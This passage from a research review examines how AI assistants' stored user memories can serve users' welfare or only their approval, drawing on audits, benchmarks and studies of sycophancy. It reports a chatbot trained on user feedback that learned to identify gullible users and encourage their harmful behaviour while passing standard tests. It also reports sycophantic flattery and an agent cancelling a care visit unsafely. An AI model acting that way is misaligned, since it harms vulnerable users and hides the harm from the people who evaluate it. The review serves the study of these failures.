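A stored preference can also harm someone other than the user. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete some test results and says it doesn't need to check first. The agent saves a note that the user doesn't want to confirm actions. Later, the user asks it to cancel a care worker's visit to a woman whose family will be there that day. The visit includes glaucoma drops, which her son isn't trained to give. Claude Sonnet 4.6 cancelled the visit unsafely in all ten runs with the note and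 in none of the ten without it. This single example doesn't show how common such failures are, but it shows how a preference that was harmless in one task can override a useful warning in another.

### Training on users' approval

The models in these tests weren't trained on feedback from the users they were given information about. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examined what happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' feedback. The main model was Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had already had safety training. In one setting, simulated users asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as gambling, drinking or violence. Some users, called "gameable", gave high ratings to answers that encouraged harmful behaviour, while the others gave high ratings to good advice.

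The chatbot received a memory of each user, including age, job, history and character traits. The memory implied that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. A language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. Each round of training made the chatbot more likely to give answers like those in the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations, and less likely to give answers like those in the lowest-rated sixteenth.

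Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful behaviour, while behaving appropriately with everyone else. In one published transcript, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considers selling medicine taken from work, and the chatbot calls the plan "clever". Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original model and the one trained with 2% gameable users. The chatbot still learned the behaviour when ordinary safety data made up three-quarters of the training data.

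The experiment used small models and simulated users designed to be exploitable, so it shows that this can happen but doesn't measure how often. Later evidence from real conversations is less direct. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella read 128 high-risk health conversations and found that in a quarter of them, ChatGPT validated unhealthy behaviour or encouraged users to rely on it too much. This is the same kind of harm, but the study doesn't show that ChatGPT targeted vulnerable people or that training on their feedback caused the harm.

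### Whether the objective explains the difference

These results suggest that information about a user protects them if the assistant's objective is their welfare, but puts them at risk if the objective is their approval. The manipulation experiment supports this most directly, because it changed the training while keeping the users' profiles the same. Before the training on feedback, the chatbot therapist rarely encouraged harmful behaviour, even with gullible users. Afterwards, it used the same information to identify which users to exploit.

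The word "gullible" may have protected users at first. In a follow-up, the chatbot often learned to manipulate slightly faster when the memory didn't describe gameable users as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that the description may have made the original model more careful.

The other tests support the rule less well. PersistBench and the study by Jain and colleagues found sycophancy in ordinary assistants, which developers had presumably trained to be both safe and pleasing. That training may well have contributed to the sycophancy, but neither study varied it to test this. Facts about a user can also mislead a model for reasons unrelated to approval. According to *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), harmless background information about a user can make a harmful request look legitimate.

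The tests also used different kinds of information. The PENGUIN profiles contained facts about people's circumstances, such as illness or unemployment, while the sycophancy tests in PersistBench used beliefs and self-images. Information about circumstances may tend to help and information about opinions may tend to harm, whatever the objective, but this can't fully explain the results either, because gullibility isn't an opinion and the facts that models revealed unasked in HUSH-Bench were often circumstances.

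A better test would give identical facts to two versions of one model, one trained on users' immediate approval and the other on how well things turned out for them. It would measure how safe each version's advice was and how much it flattered users. Until someone does this, it seems reasonable to believe that the training objective matters a great deal, but not that a good objective would make every stored fact safe.

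### Forgetting as a safeguard

If an assistant can exploit someone's vulnerability, it may be better for the assistant to have no information about it. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit than users because a model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its answer. It can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

If a chatbot forgets which users are gullible, this could remove the reward for exploiting them. Suppose 2% of users are gullible, and approve of encouragement to gamble 90% of the time but of honest advice only 10% of the time. For everyone else, the figures are reversed. A chatbot that can't tell users apart gets approval 88% of the time if it is honest with everyone, and 12% if it encourages everyone to gamble, so training on approval favours honesty. A chatbot that recognises the gullible users can get 90%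 by encouraging only them to gamble and being honest with the rest, so training favours exploiting them.

There are other reasons to retain less about users. Pulipaka and colleagues advise developers that the most effective way to avoid leakage and sycophancy is to stop systems from storing inappropriate memories or reusing them indiscriminately. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella favour using profiles to make health advice safer, but warn that this would mean reading and retaining more personal information, which could enable surveillance. They suggest profiles that stay on the user's device, expire or remain under the user's control.

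The main reply is that the model may infer the vulnerability again. Williams and colleagues tested this with a population in which half the users were gameable. In one version, they removed the memory and left only subtle hints in what users wrote. The chatbot had difficulty telling the two groups apart after one message but not after two. In another version, all users began with identical messages, so the chatbot could learn about them only from their later replies. It still behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users, compared with 20% with the others.

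Deleting one sentence from a profile may achieve little, because other details can also give a vulnerability away. In a third version, the memory was still there but the two groups differed only in their favourite colour, and the chatbot learned to exploit users who liked red. In HUSH-Bench, Xu and colleagues planted a sensitive disclosure that the memory systems retrieved in only 23% to 30% of cases. Three of the four models still brought up a lot of personal history, because related entries were available.

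But inference from a conversation is less reliable than a stored label, and this matters more when vulnerable users are rare. If the 75% and 20% rates also applied when 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot would behave harmfully towards 15 gullible users and 196 others in every thousand. In the example above, it would lose far more approval than it gained, so training would discourage the behavior. Forgetting therefore makes targeting harder, especially in short conversations with people who reveal little about themselves. Some risk remains because the chatbot could wait for stronger evidence before exploiting anyone.

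A summary trained only to predict approval wouldn't provide even this protection, because gullibility helps predict approval. In the example, recording which users are gullible takes 0.14 bits and provides 0.049 bits about whether a user will approve of encouragement to gamble. Under the information bottleneck formula of Tishby and colleagues, recording this is better than leaving the summary empty once β exceeds about 2.9. But in the betting app, when problem gamblers clicked only slightly more often than keen bettors, separating the two groups required a β of more than 200. So this kind of training tends to preserve the vulnerabilities that an assistant could exploit to gain approval.

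If such training discards the user's penicillin allergy, a model can't infer it from the conversation as easily as it can infer that she is gullible. Gullibility may show within two messages, but nothing in a question about a sinus infection suggests an allergy. Discarding the allergy also does little to protect her, since it is hard to see how an assistant could exploit it to win her approval.

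## Observations of deployed assistants and recommender systems

Most of the tests so far used invented users or planted facts. Deployed systems have real users, but companies rarely let outsiders see what those systems store. However, European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the data a company holds about them.

### What ChatGPT saved about its users

Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this right for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, an audit of ChatGPT's memory. They recruited 80 regular users, mostly in Europe and the United States, who requested their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donated them. The version of memory in the study saved notes by calling an internal tool, and the exported histories recorded each call, so the researchers could read 2,050 saved notes and the messages that had prompted them.

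Users had asked ChatGPT to save only 4% of these memories. Dash and colleagues identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", which would miss requests phrased in other ways. But Garimella got a similar result in a larger audit, *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, which used a language model to label 12,112 memories from 766 users. Only 0.6% showed signs of an explicit request.

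In the smaller audit, GPT-4o labelled 28% of the memories as containing personal data under European law, such as names or details of someone's finances. It put 7% in the law's more protected categories, which include health and religion. About 90 memories, 61% of that 7%, involved health, and about a third of the people with any memories had at least one about their health. These shares are approximate, because when Dash and colleagues checked 100 memories by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o 74% of the time on average.

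GPT-4o also found psychological information in 52% of the memories. The definition included anything a person wants or prefers, so most of these memories were less intrusive than the label suggests. Such desires appeared in 73% of the psychological memories, and emotions in 14%. Some of these memories do bear on welfare, such as one recording that a user relied heavily on ChatGPT for advice because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

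ChatGPT's memory is therefore far from a summary that keeps only what predicts preferences. It recorded one user's rheumatoid arthritis, and Garimella found 23 memories with medical details, several listing drugs and doses. But about 65% of the memories in the larger audit contained nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how someone works.

The memories were mostly accurate. GPT-4o classified 77% of those in the smaller audit as stating or paraphrasing something the user had said, and 9% as having weak support or none. For example, ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for similar bands. That mistake is harmless, but a similar one about a medicine might cause harm.

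### Facts that never reached memory

These audits can't show how many facts about welfare ChatGPT failed to save. If users in the smaller audit had mentioned 100 different facts about their health, ChatGPT would have saved nearly all of them, since the audit found roughly 90 health memories. If they had mentioned 1,000, it would have saved fewer than one in ten. The audit measured what share of the memories concerned health, which doesn't tell a user with an allergy how likely ChatGPT is to save it.

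ChatGPT may have left a lot of personal information out of its memories. Dash and colleagues analysed conversations containing 22,971 messages, only 9% of which led to a memory. GPT-4o flagged 61% of the rest as containing personal information. Much of that information may have been trivial or already in memory, so the 61% doesn't measure how much was lost.

The donated histories contain both the conversations and the memories, so researchers could measure the loss directly by listing the distinct health facts each person mentioned and checking which ones ChatGPT saved. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella have already extracted health facts from other donated histories to judge the safety of ChatGPT's advice.

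Even if ChatGPT had saved very few of these facts, that wouldn't show that training on preferences was responsible, because OpenAI had said it was trying to keep such facts out.

### OpenAI's rules on sensitive facts

OpenAI said in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* that it was steering ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details" unless a user explicitly asked. Dash and colleagues found a similar statement in OpenAI's help pages in January 2026, so they treat the health memories as a gap between policy and practice.

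OpenAI's more recent statements are harder to interpret. By October 2026, OpenAI was telling users that sensitive information "can appear in Memory" if they share it. But in September, another help page still said that ChatGPT was trained not to remember health details unasked. OpenAI's privacy notice for ChatGPT's health feature says that conversations using the feature can create memories. These statements could all be true if the training is imperfect or has exceptions, but a user can't tell from them whether ChatGPT will remember an allergy she mentions while planning a holiday.

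A rule against saving health details would remove the penicillin allergy even if the summariser rated it as important. That would protect the user's privacy but make her somewhat less safe. Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025) has an example of the benefit she might lose. OpenAI's Christina Wadsworth Kaplan asked ChatGPT which vaccinations to get for a trip. It recommended the four a nurse had suggested, plus a fifth based on lab results Wadsworth Kaplan had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed. This is a single anecdote from the company that makes the product, but this kind of help depends on keeping a health fact from one conversation to the next.

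The audits also covered an older system, the individual notes that ChatGPT saved, rather than the background process that has drawn on past chats since 2025. OpenAI launched a more capable version of that process on 4 June 2026, according to *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* (Bonifacic, 2026). In OpenAI's own tests, the new version recalled relevant facts better than the earlier systems, so the audits' figures may not apply to it.

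The new system is also harder to audit. A saved note stays until someone deletes or changes it, but OpenAI says information drawn from past chats can change as ChatGPT updates what is most useful to remember. A user's allergy could therefore disappear from memory without the user doing anything. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT remembers, but the summary may omit details that ChatGPT can still use. If the allergy isn't in the summary, an auditor would have to ask questions to find out whether ChatGPT can still use it. Even these questions might not reveal information that OpenAI uses only for safety, separately from memory.

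### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

A summary trained on approval also depends on how well approval tracks welfare. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied this in conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, looking for three ways a conversation might disempower the user. Claude might encourage a false belief, for example by confirming that the government is stalking the user. It might make a moral judgement for the user, such as declaring a partner toxic. Or it might take over a personal decision, for example by writing romantic messages that the user sends word for word.

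The main sample was 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model screened out clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest on a four-point scale from "none" to "severe". The researchers worked mostly from statistics and summaries of groups of conversations to protect users' privacy. Over 95% of the model's ratings were within one point of human ratings in a check, but that is a fairly loose standard on a four-point scale, so the exact rates are uncertain.

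About 1 conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and severe cases of the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe cases were much more common in some areas, occurring in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those about health and wellness. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis. Disempowerment was more likely when users were vulnerable.

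These ratings describe the risk of harm, and signs that the harm had happened were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% they appeared to have acted against their own values, such as by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are too low, because people who regret following advice often don't go back and tell the assistant.

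The researchers also examined a second sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. So did conversations in which users seemed to have actually adopted a false belief. But when users seemed to have accepted a moral judgement or taken an action that conflicted with their values, the share was substantially below average.

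The likely explanation is that people rate a conversation lower when they notice the harm. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy thinks the assistant helped uncover it, while someone who regrets a message knows that something went wrong. The researchers identified the second kind of harm partly by expressions of regret, so its low ratings are expected. Still, the pattern suggests that approval is likely to be a poor guide to welfare when users haven't noticed the harm by the time they rate the answer. For example, a user with a penicillin allergy might give a thumbs up to an answer that recommends amoxicillin and only later develop hives.

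The ratings don't show that disempowerment made people like the conversations. Users who confide in Claude may be fond of it and rate it highly whatever it says, and the study couldn't test how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. A flagged conversation also isn't always bad for the user. Some people may want to hand over certain decisions, and whether that is bad for them is part of the dispute over preference and welfare.

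Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the reward model choose the best from sets of increasing size. A preference for or against disempowering answers would have changed how often it chose them as the sets grew, but their frequency changed little. The reward model therefore didn't show the apparent bias towards such answers found in users' ratings, nor did it correct for that bias.

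### ChatGPT's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that seems to have put too much weight on users' approval. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) says that the updated ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

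OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness and safety. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It notes that a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

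Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI says that memory made the effects of sycophancy worse in some cases, but that the company has no evidence of a general effect. This fits laboratory tests in which information about the user increased flattery in some models but not others.

The mistake got through because OpenAI relied on approval again when it tested the update. A small group of users seemed to like the new model and the company's automated tests looked good, but none of its tests before release measured sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. A company that uses approval both to train a model and to check the result is likely to miss any harm that users don't notice.

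OpenAI changed its use of feedback, memory and newer data in the same update and then withdrew the whole model, so the public evidence can't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data mattered.

### Twitter's ranking and what users wanted

Recommender systems usually learn from what people do, such as clicking or replying, rather than from ratings. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested how well tweets chosen this way match what people say they want. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order,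 including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the latest tweets, in standard deviations:

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices only slightly better than the latest tweets, a poor result for a system that could choose from a much larger pool. For political tweets, they preferred the latest ones by a small margin of 0.18 standard deviations. If the answers followed a normal distribution, people would prefer a random political tweet from the latest ten to one chosen by the algorithm about 55% of the time.

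The political tweets selected by the algorithm were also more hostile to the other side (+0.24) and made readers feel worse about that side (−0.17). Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A developer who looked only at time spent would have concluded that users preferred the algorithm's feed.

Asking people what they want didn't solve every problem. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets that each person had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. It was about as hostile to the other side as the algorithm's feed was. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, so the result is weak evidence of what a platform could do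 with a larger pool. The feed also used each person's actual ratings, which a real system would have to predict.

The Twitter study measured immediate reactions, which may not last. Milli and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment by Guess and others on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. It measured people's hostility towards the other political side between two weeks and three months after the experiment started, and found no significant effect. The unwanted tweets may therefore have annoyed people without changing how they felt in the long run. The Twitter study's participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

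### Lost information or the wrong objective

A person who often replies angrily to political tweets might wish that Twitter would stop showing them. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies. It might have kept showing this person political tweets because its summary of the user didn't distinguish angry replies from friendly ones. Or the summary might have distinguished them, but the ranking rewarded both. The feed would look the same in either case, but the first problem requires a better summary and the second a better objective.

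A platform could find out which it was by training one model to predict people's survey answers from the stored user vectors and another to predict them from the full histories. If both predicted well, the vectors contained the information and the ranking did not use it. If only the second did, the vectors had probably lost it. If neither did, the histories may never have contained it, and the platform would have to ask users. In the notation used earlier, this compares I(W; Z) with I(W; X), where W is what the person says they want. A weak model could miss information that is present, so a failure would be less conclusive than a success.

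In the Claude study, the model that rated users' vulnerability read the same conversation as Claude. Where signs of vulnerability came before Claude's harmful answer, Claude probably had access to them too, so information lost from a summary is unlikely to explain the answer. More likely, Claude failed to recognise the signs, or its training hadn't taught it to respond well. But the study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't detect harm caused by Claude lacking a fact from an earlier one.

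The best test of ChatGPT's memory would be to change what the assistant remembers. With users' consent, OpenAI could have the model answer each of their past health questions twice, once with the stored memory as it was and once with the missing health facts added. Comparing the answers would show whether the omissions had made them less safe, and so whether better memory alone could have helped protect those users. Outside researchers rarely have the access needed for such studies, although Anthropic has run a pilot in which three outside institutions designed their own studies of Claude's usage data.

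## Attempts to keep welfare information separately

A developer whose summaries lose facts about welfare can change what the summaries have to predict. In the information bottleneck of Tishby and colleagues, this means adding a second target, so that the best summary minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Z; Y) − γ I(Z; W)

The new number, γ, is how many bits the designer is willing to add to the summary's size to gain one more bit of information about welfare. When γ is zero, the objective is the same as the preference-only one.

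In the betting app, both kinds of bettor click with probability 0.9, so no value of β makes the summary separate problem gamblers from keen bettors. Separating them takes 0.094 bits and adds no information about clicks, but all 0.094 bits are about problem gambling (W). Once a summary separates fans from bettors, the further split is therefore worthwhile whenever γ exceeds 1.

The weight γ has to be larger if the history is only weak evidence of the problem. Suppose the app can observe only late-night deposits. One bettor in ten makes them, half of those bettors are problem gamblers, and half of all problem gamblers make them. Recording the deposits still takes 0.094 bits but provides only 0.018 bits about problem gambling, so γ has to exceed 5.2.

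The developer could also keep the flag for problem gambling in a separate record. The flag would then take 0.141 bits, an extra 0.047, because the main summary could no longer be used to rule out the fans. But the developer could set separate rules for who reads the flag and when to delete it.

### Choosing the weights

Bottlenecks with several targets are an old idea. *Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2013), which dates from a 2001 conference, gives a general form, and *Multi-Task Variational Information Bottleneck* (2020) adapts it to neural networks. Stiles and Wornell (2026), in *Optimal Multitask Representations Under a Rate Constraint*, point out that measuring how well a summary predicts a weighted set of targets is equivalent to measuring how well it predicts a single target drawn at random in proportion to its weight. The new objective is therefore an ordinary bottleneck, and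 it still doesn't reward keeping facts that don't help predict any of its targets.

Weighting each target by how often it comes up gives rare targets little weight. If problem gambling matters in one interaction in a hundred, γ is β/99, and the split is worthwhile only when β exceeds 99. Stiles and Wornell find a similar pattern for numerical targets. In one of their examples, a common target needs moderate precision and a rare one supports much finer predictions. With 8 bits available, the best summary uses them all for the common target. The rare target gets the larger share only above about 24 bits.

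In another experiment, networks trained on images of simple shapes had to predict horizontal position often and vertical position rarely but precisely. The priorities reversed at about 5.3 bits, almost exactly as the theory predicted. The tasks were designed to show this effect, so it may be uncommon in practice. Still, because bits don't measure harm, a developer with a small bit budget would have to weight welfare by the harm at stake.

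### Naming and labelling welfare

The main difficulty is still that someone must name W in advance. *PSG-Agent* (2025), a safety system for AI agents, extracts a user profile with fixed fields for demographic context, health and psychological stability, and emotional state. A penicillin allergy belongs in the health field, but an eviction notice or a plan to save for a degree has no obvious place.

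Someone must also label W. Users produce preference labels by choosing, but identifying problem gamblers may take a questionnaire or a clinical interview. If 2% of users are problem gamblers, screening 1,000 users would find about 20. A label that is easier to collect, such as whether a user has asked for a spending limit, would train the summary to identify people who ask for limits, and many problem gamblers may never ask.

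Labels are easier to get for facts that users state outright. A language model can extract these facts from the history, much as a small model extracted lasting instructions in the compaction experiments. But if the extractor misses the remark about hives, training won't reward the summary for keeping it.

One way to avoid naming W is to train the summary to reconstruct the entire history. Stiles and Wornell tested something similar on photographs of faces. They trained one kind of code to reconstruct a photograph's features and another to predict five attributes, such as wavy hair. They tested both on four other attributes, such as eyeglasses. The narrowly trained codes did better below about 21 bits, and the reconstruction codes did better above that. An all-purpose summary therefore seems to need enough bits to outperform a narrow one. We can't infer from this how many sentences a user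 profile would need, but a 50-word profile may well be too short.

### Learning first and applying preferences later

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans asks whether developers should build preferences into a predictor's training or apply them to its predictions afterwards. Gans uses "preferences" to mean how bad different errors are, not a user's tastes.

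Suppose the betting app estimates each bettor's chance of being a problem gambler, and missing one is seven times as bad as a false alarm. The developer could build this ratio into the training loss and offer the spending tool to anyone who scores above 0.5. Or the developer could train for accurate probabilities and offer the tool whenever the probability is at least

(cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case) = 1 / (1 + 7) = 12.5%

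With unlimited data and model capacity, the two methods would lead to the same decisions. In practice, data and capacity are limited, so the loss function also affects which distinctions the model learns.

Gans assumes that including error costs in training makes sharper distinctions less rewarding to learn, and that it reduces the reward more for more informative predictors. He also assumes that the resulting predictors can be ranked from less to more informative. Under these assumptions, the model trained with error costs gives probabilities that cluster closer to the average. The model trained without them is then at least as good for every decision about the outcome, provided its user applies the right cutoff.

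For example, suppose the model trained without error costs gives half the bettors a probability of 2% and the other half 18%. The app offers the tool only to the second half, and the average cost per bettor is 0.48, where a false alarm counts as 1. If training with error costs moves the probabilities to 8% and 12%, nobody reaches the 12.5% cutoff, so the app offers the tool to no one and the average cost rises to 0.70. Changing the cutoff wouldn't help, because the model no longer separates the groups well enough.

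Gans shows that, for the standard weighted loss, the assumption about sharper distinctions holds only if neither weight exceeds 1. A developer who wants missed cases to count seven times as much as false alarms can meet this condition by giving missed cases a weight of 1 and false alarms a weight of one seventh. Weights of 7 and 1 keep the same ratio but raise the reward for learning, and the effect reverses.

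The conclusion can also reverse if people can't use detailed probabilities. Gans cites a study in which radiologists often overrode confident AI predictions with their own less accurate judgements. A cruder predictor is better if the effort it saves outweighs the information it loses. The small assistant in the POPI experiments, which did better with 50 tokens than with 3,000, may be a similar case. But a developer can often keep the detailed predictor and simplify only what the reader sees.

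The theorem applies most directly to a single yes-or-no flag in a user's record. It supports training the flag to be an accurate probability and deciding later how cautious to be. It doesn't cover a whole summary, which has to serve many outcomes, because one often can't rank the predictors in that case. It also addresses a different fault, since a preference-only summary predicts the wrong outcome, while Gans's weighted predictor predicts the right outcome but weighs the errors too early. By analogy, though, it supports recording the penicillin allergy as a fact and deciding how much it matters when the user asks a question. The theorem doesn't account for the privacy risk of storing facts that nobody uses.

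### OpenAI's safety summaries

ChatGPT already has a separate record for one kind of welfare information. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier conversations written by a model trained for safety reasoning. OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when relevant to a serious safety concern. They aren't meant for personalisation or long-term memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists helped decide when to create a note and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

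The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others. A request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something quite different if the user talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI tested its updates on conversations designed to resemble such high-risk situations and reported how much the rate of safe responses improved:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
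| Across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

The second row is the one relevant to the summaries, because within a single conversation the model can usually still read the earlier messages. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to use the information more carefully, so the gain in that row isn't due to the summaries alone.

The announcement doesn't give the rates before or after the change. An improvement of 39% could mean a rise from 20% to 28%, or from 70% to 97%. Because no rate can exceed 100%, ChatGPT must have been failing a large share of these difficult tests before the change. If the improvements are relative, the earlier rates across conversations were at most 72% for suicide and self-harm and 66% for harm to others. If they are percentage points, the earlier rates were at most 61% and 48%.

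In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factuality, on a scale from 1 to 5. The factuality score is a concern for notes about whether someone might kill themselves. It could mean that most notes contain a small error, or that one in six is badly wrong and the rest are perfect.

The announcement also omits the false-alarm rate, which could matter even if it is low. If one user in 1,000 needed a note and the system also wrote one for 1% of everyone else, about ten out of eleven notes would be about people who didn't need one. OpenAI doesn't say how long it keeps the notes or whether users can read and correct them.

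OpenAI found "no meaningful user preference" between everyday responses written with and without the notes, and presents this as reassurance that the notes don't spoil ordinary conversations. The result also means that a summary writer trained only on choices between such responses would get almost no reward for including the notes, even though they probably helped make ChatGPT safer in the high-risk tests.

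This is the closest we have to real-world evidence of a W that matters for welfare and barely affects Y. But OpenAI reports the comparison only for everyday chats, where the notes should seldom matter. In high-risk conversations, users might well have a preference, possibly for the less careful answer. Such conversations are rare, so they would add little to the reward in a training set drawn from ordinary use.

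OpenAI avoided the problem by deciding in advance which facts the notes should cover. The notes therefore don't help with anything outside that list, such as a penicillin allergy.

### Keeping the original conversations

If a system keeps the original conversations, nobody has to decide beforehand which facts matter. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, compared two ways to answer questions about a user's past conversations. One gave the model, GPT-5-mini, the full history. The other gave it the most relevant facts from a list that a smaller model had extracted beforehand. On the longest histories, the list was about 3% of the length of the original. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

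| Test | Full history | Extracted facts |
|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval (facts from very long histories) | 82.4% | 49.0% |
| LoCoMo (facts and reasoning from shorter histories) | 92.9% | 57.7% |
| PersonaMem v2 (personal details, habits and preferences) | 69.8% | 62.5% |

The extracted facts did nearly as well as the full history on the test that covers habits and preferences, and far worse on the other two. A developer who evaluated the memory only on habits and preferences could easily conclude that it had lost very little. But the full history helps only if the model can use it. A weaker model with the full history scored 48.2% on LongMemEval, no better than GPT-5-mini with the extracted facts.

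At the study's prices, rereading the full history cost about 2.9 cents per question. Extracting the facts cost 4.4 cents once, and each question then cost 0.13 cents. Pollertlam and Kornsuwannawit calculate that the extracted facts become cheaper after about ten questions, but this assumes a 90% discount for text that the provider has processed recently. A user who comes back days later would probably not get the discount, and the extracted facts would then be cheaper from the second question.

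Searching the history takes less computation than rereading it. In *When Your Agent Opens the Chat App*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let a model search unmodified chat logs by keyword, read the messages around each match and search again. This method averaged 58.2% across six tests, compared with 53.2% for the best system that had organised the history in advance, and took about five model calls per question. Other systems combine the two approaches. *JustMem* (2026) describes one that consults the original conversation only when its compact memory isn't enough, and the system in *Forget Freely, Grep Later* (2026) compresses the working conversation but keeps a complete searchable log.

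The questions in these tests are directly about the fact that the model has to find. But a keyword search for "sinus infection" won't find "penicillin gives me hives", so the assistant has to search for allergies before recommending an antibiotic. A strong model may well do so unprompted, and a developer can also require it. To write such a rule, the developer also has to specify W, but they can add a forgotten topic later because the old conversations will still be there.

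### Asking the user

An assistant could ask "Are you allergic to any antibiotics?" before answering. This needs no stored history, and it reveals allergies that the user never mentioned or has only just discovered. In the PENGUIN experiments, asking just a few questions improved answers considerably.

People also seem to need prompting about what to disclose. In *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (2026), 8 of 15 participants looking for health information said the empty text box left them unsure what to disclose. Some asked only broad questions, such as what commonly causes stomach pain, without describing their own symptoms. However, *A Conditional Companion* (2026) reports that people with mental health disorders told chatbots things they often withheld from other people, partly because they didn't expect to be judged. Both studies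 are small, so they show that these reactions occur but not how common they are.

Asking works less well for problem gambling, because someone who has lost control of their betting may deny it or not recognise it. Asking also takes the user's time, and an assistant that asked about every possible risk would be too tiresome to use. *Is That Clear?* (2026) raises the possibility that clarifying questions make users feel better understood and so affect how much they rely on the answer. If they rely on it more, a bad answer could do more harm after a good question.

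### Feedback after the outcome

Another remedy is to change Y itself, by asking users for their rating after they have seen how the advice turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulates this with a language model playing a customer who consults a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. The customer rates the chatbot only after learning whether the product meets their needs. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings can gain by making a product sound better than it is. This no longer works with hindsight ratings, because the chatbot's claims don't change whether the product meets the customer's needs.

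Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of a small model, Llama 3 8B, on 200 people. Participants had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about features they couldn't see. They rated it after deciding what to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met the requirement:

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
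|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

True utility was −1 for a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. The immediate ratings were almost the same for both chatbots, although one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. A summary trained on immediate ratings would have missed this harm too.

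Liang and colleagues trained chatbots and didn't test user summaries, but their method could help keep the allergy in a summary. A user who develops hives after taking amoxicillin would give the advice a low rating in hindsight, so recording her allergy would help predict the rating. Y would then contain some of the information that was previously only in W.

But collecting such ratings from real patients would mean waiting for some of them to be harmed. Simulating the outcome avoids this only if the simulation includes her allergy and the fact that amoxicillin is a penicillin, so the developer needs the full history during training. People in a shopping experiment also learn the outcome quickly, whereas a plan to save for a degree may take years to fail. And hindsight doesn't help when people never discover the harm, as with the Claude users who adopted false beliefs and still tended to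 rate the conversations highly.

### Data minimisation and misuse

Europe's General Data Protection Regulation limits how much of this information a company may keep and for how long. Personal data must be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing, a principle known as data minimisation. Companies usually need a specific justification, such as explicit consent, to keep health information.

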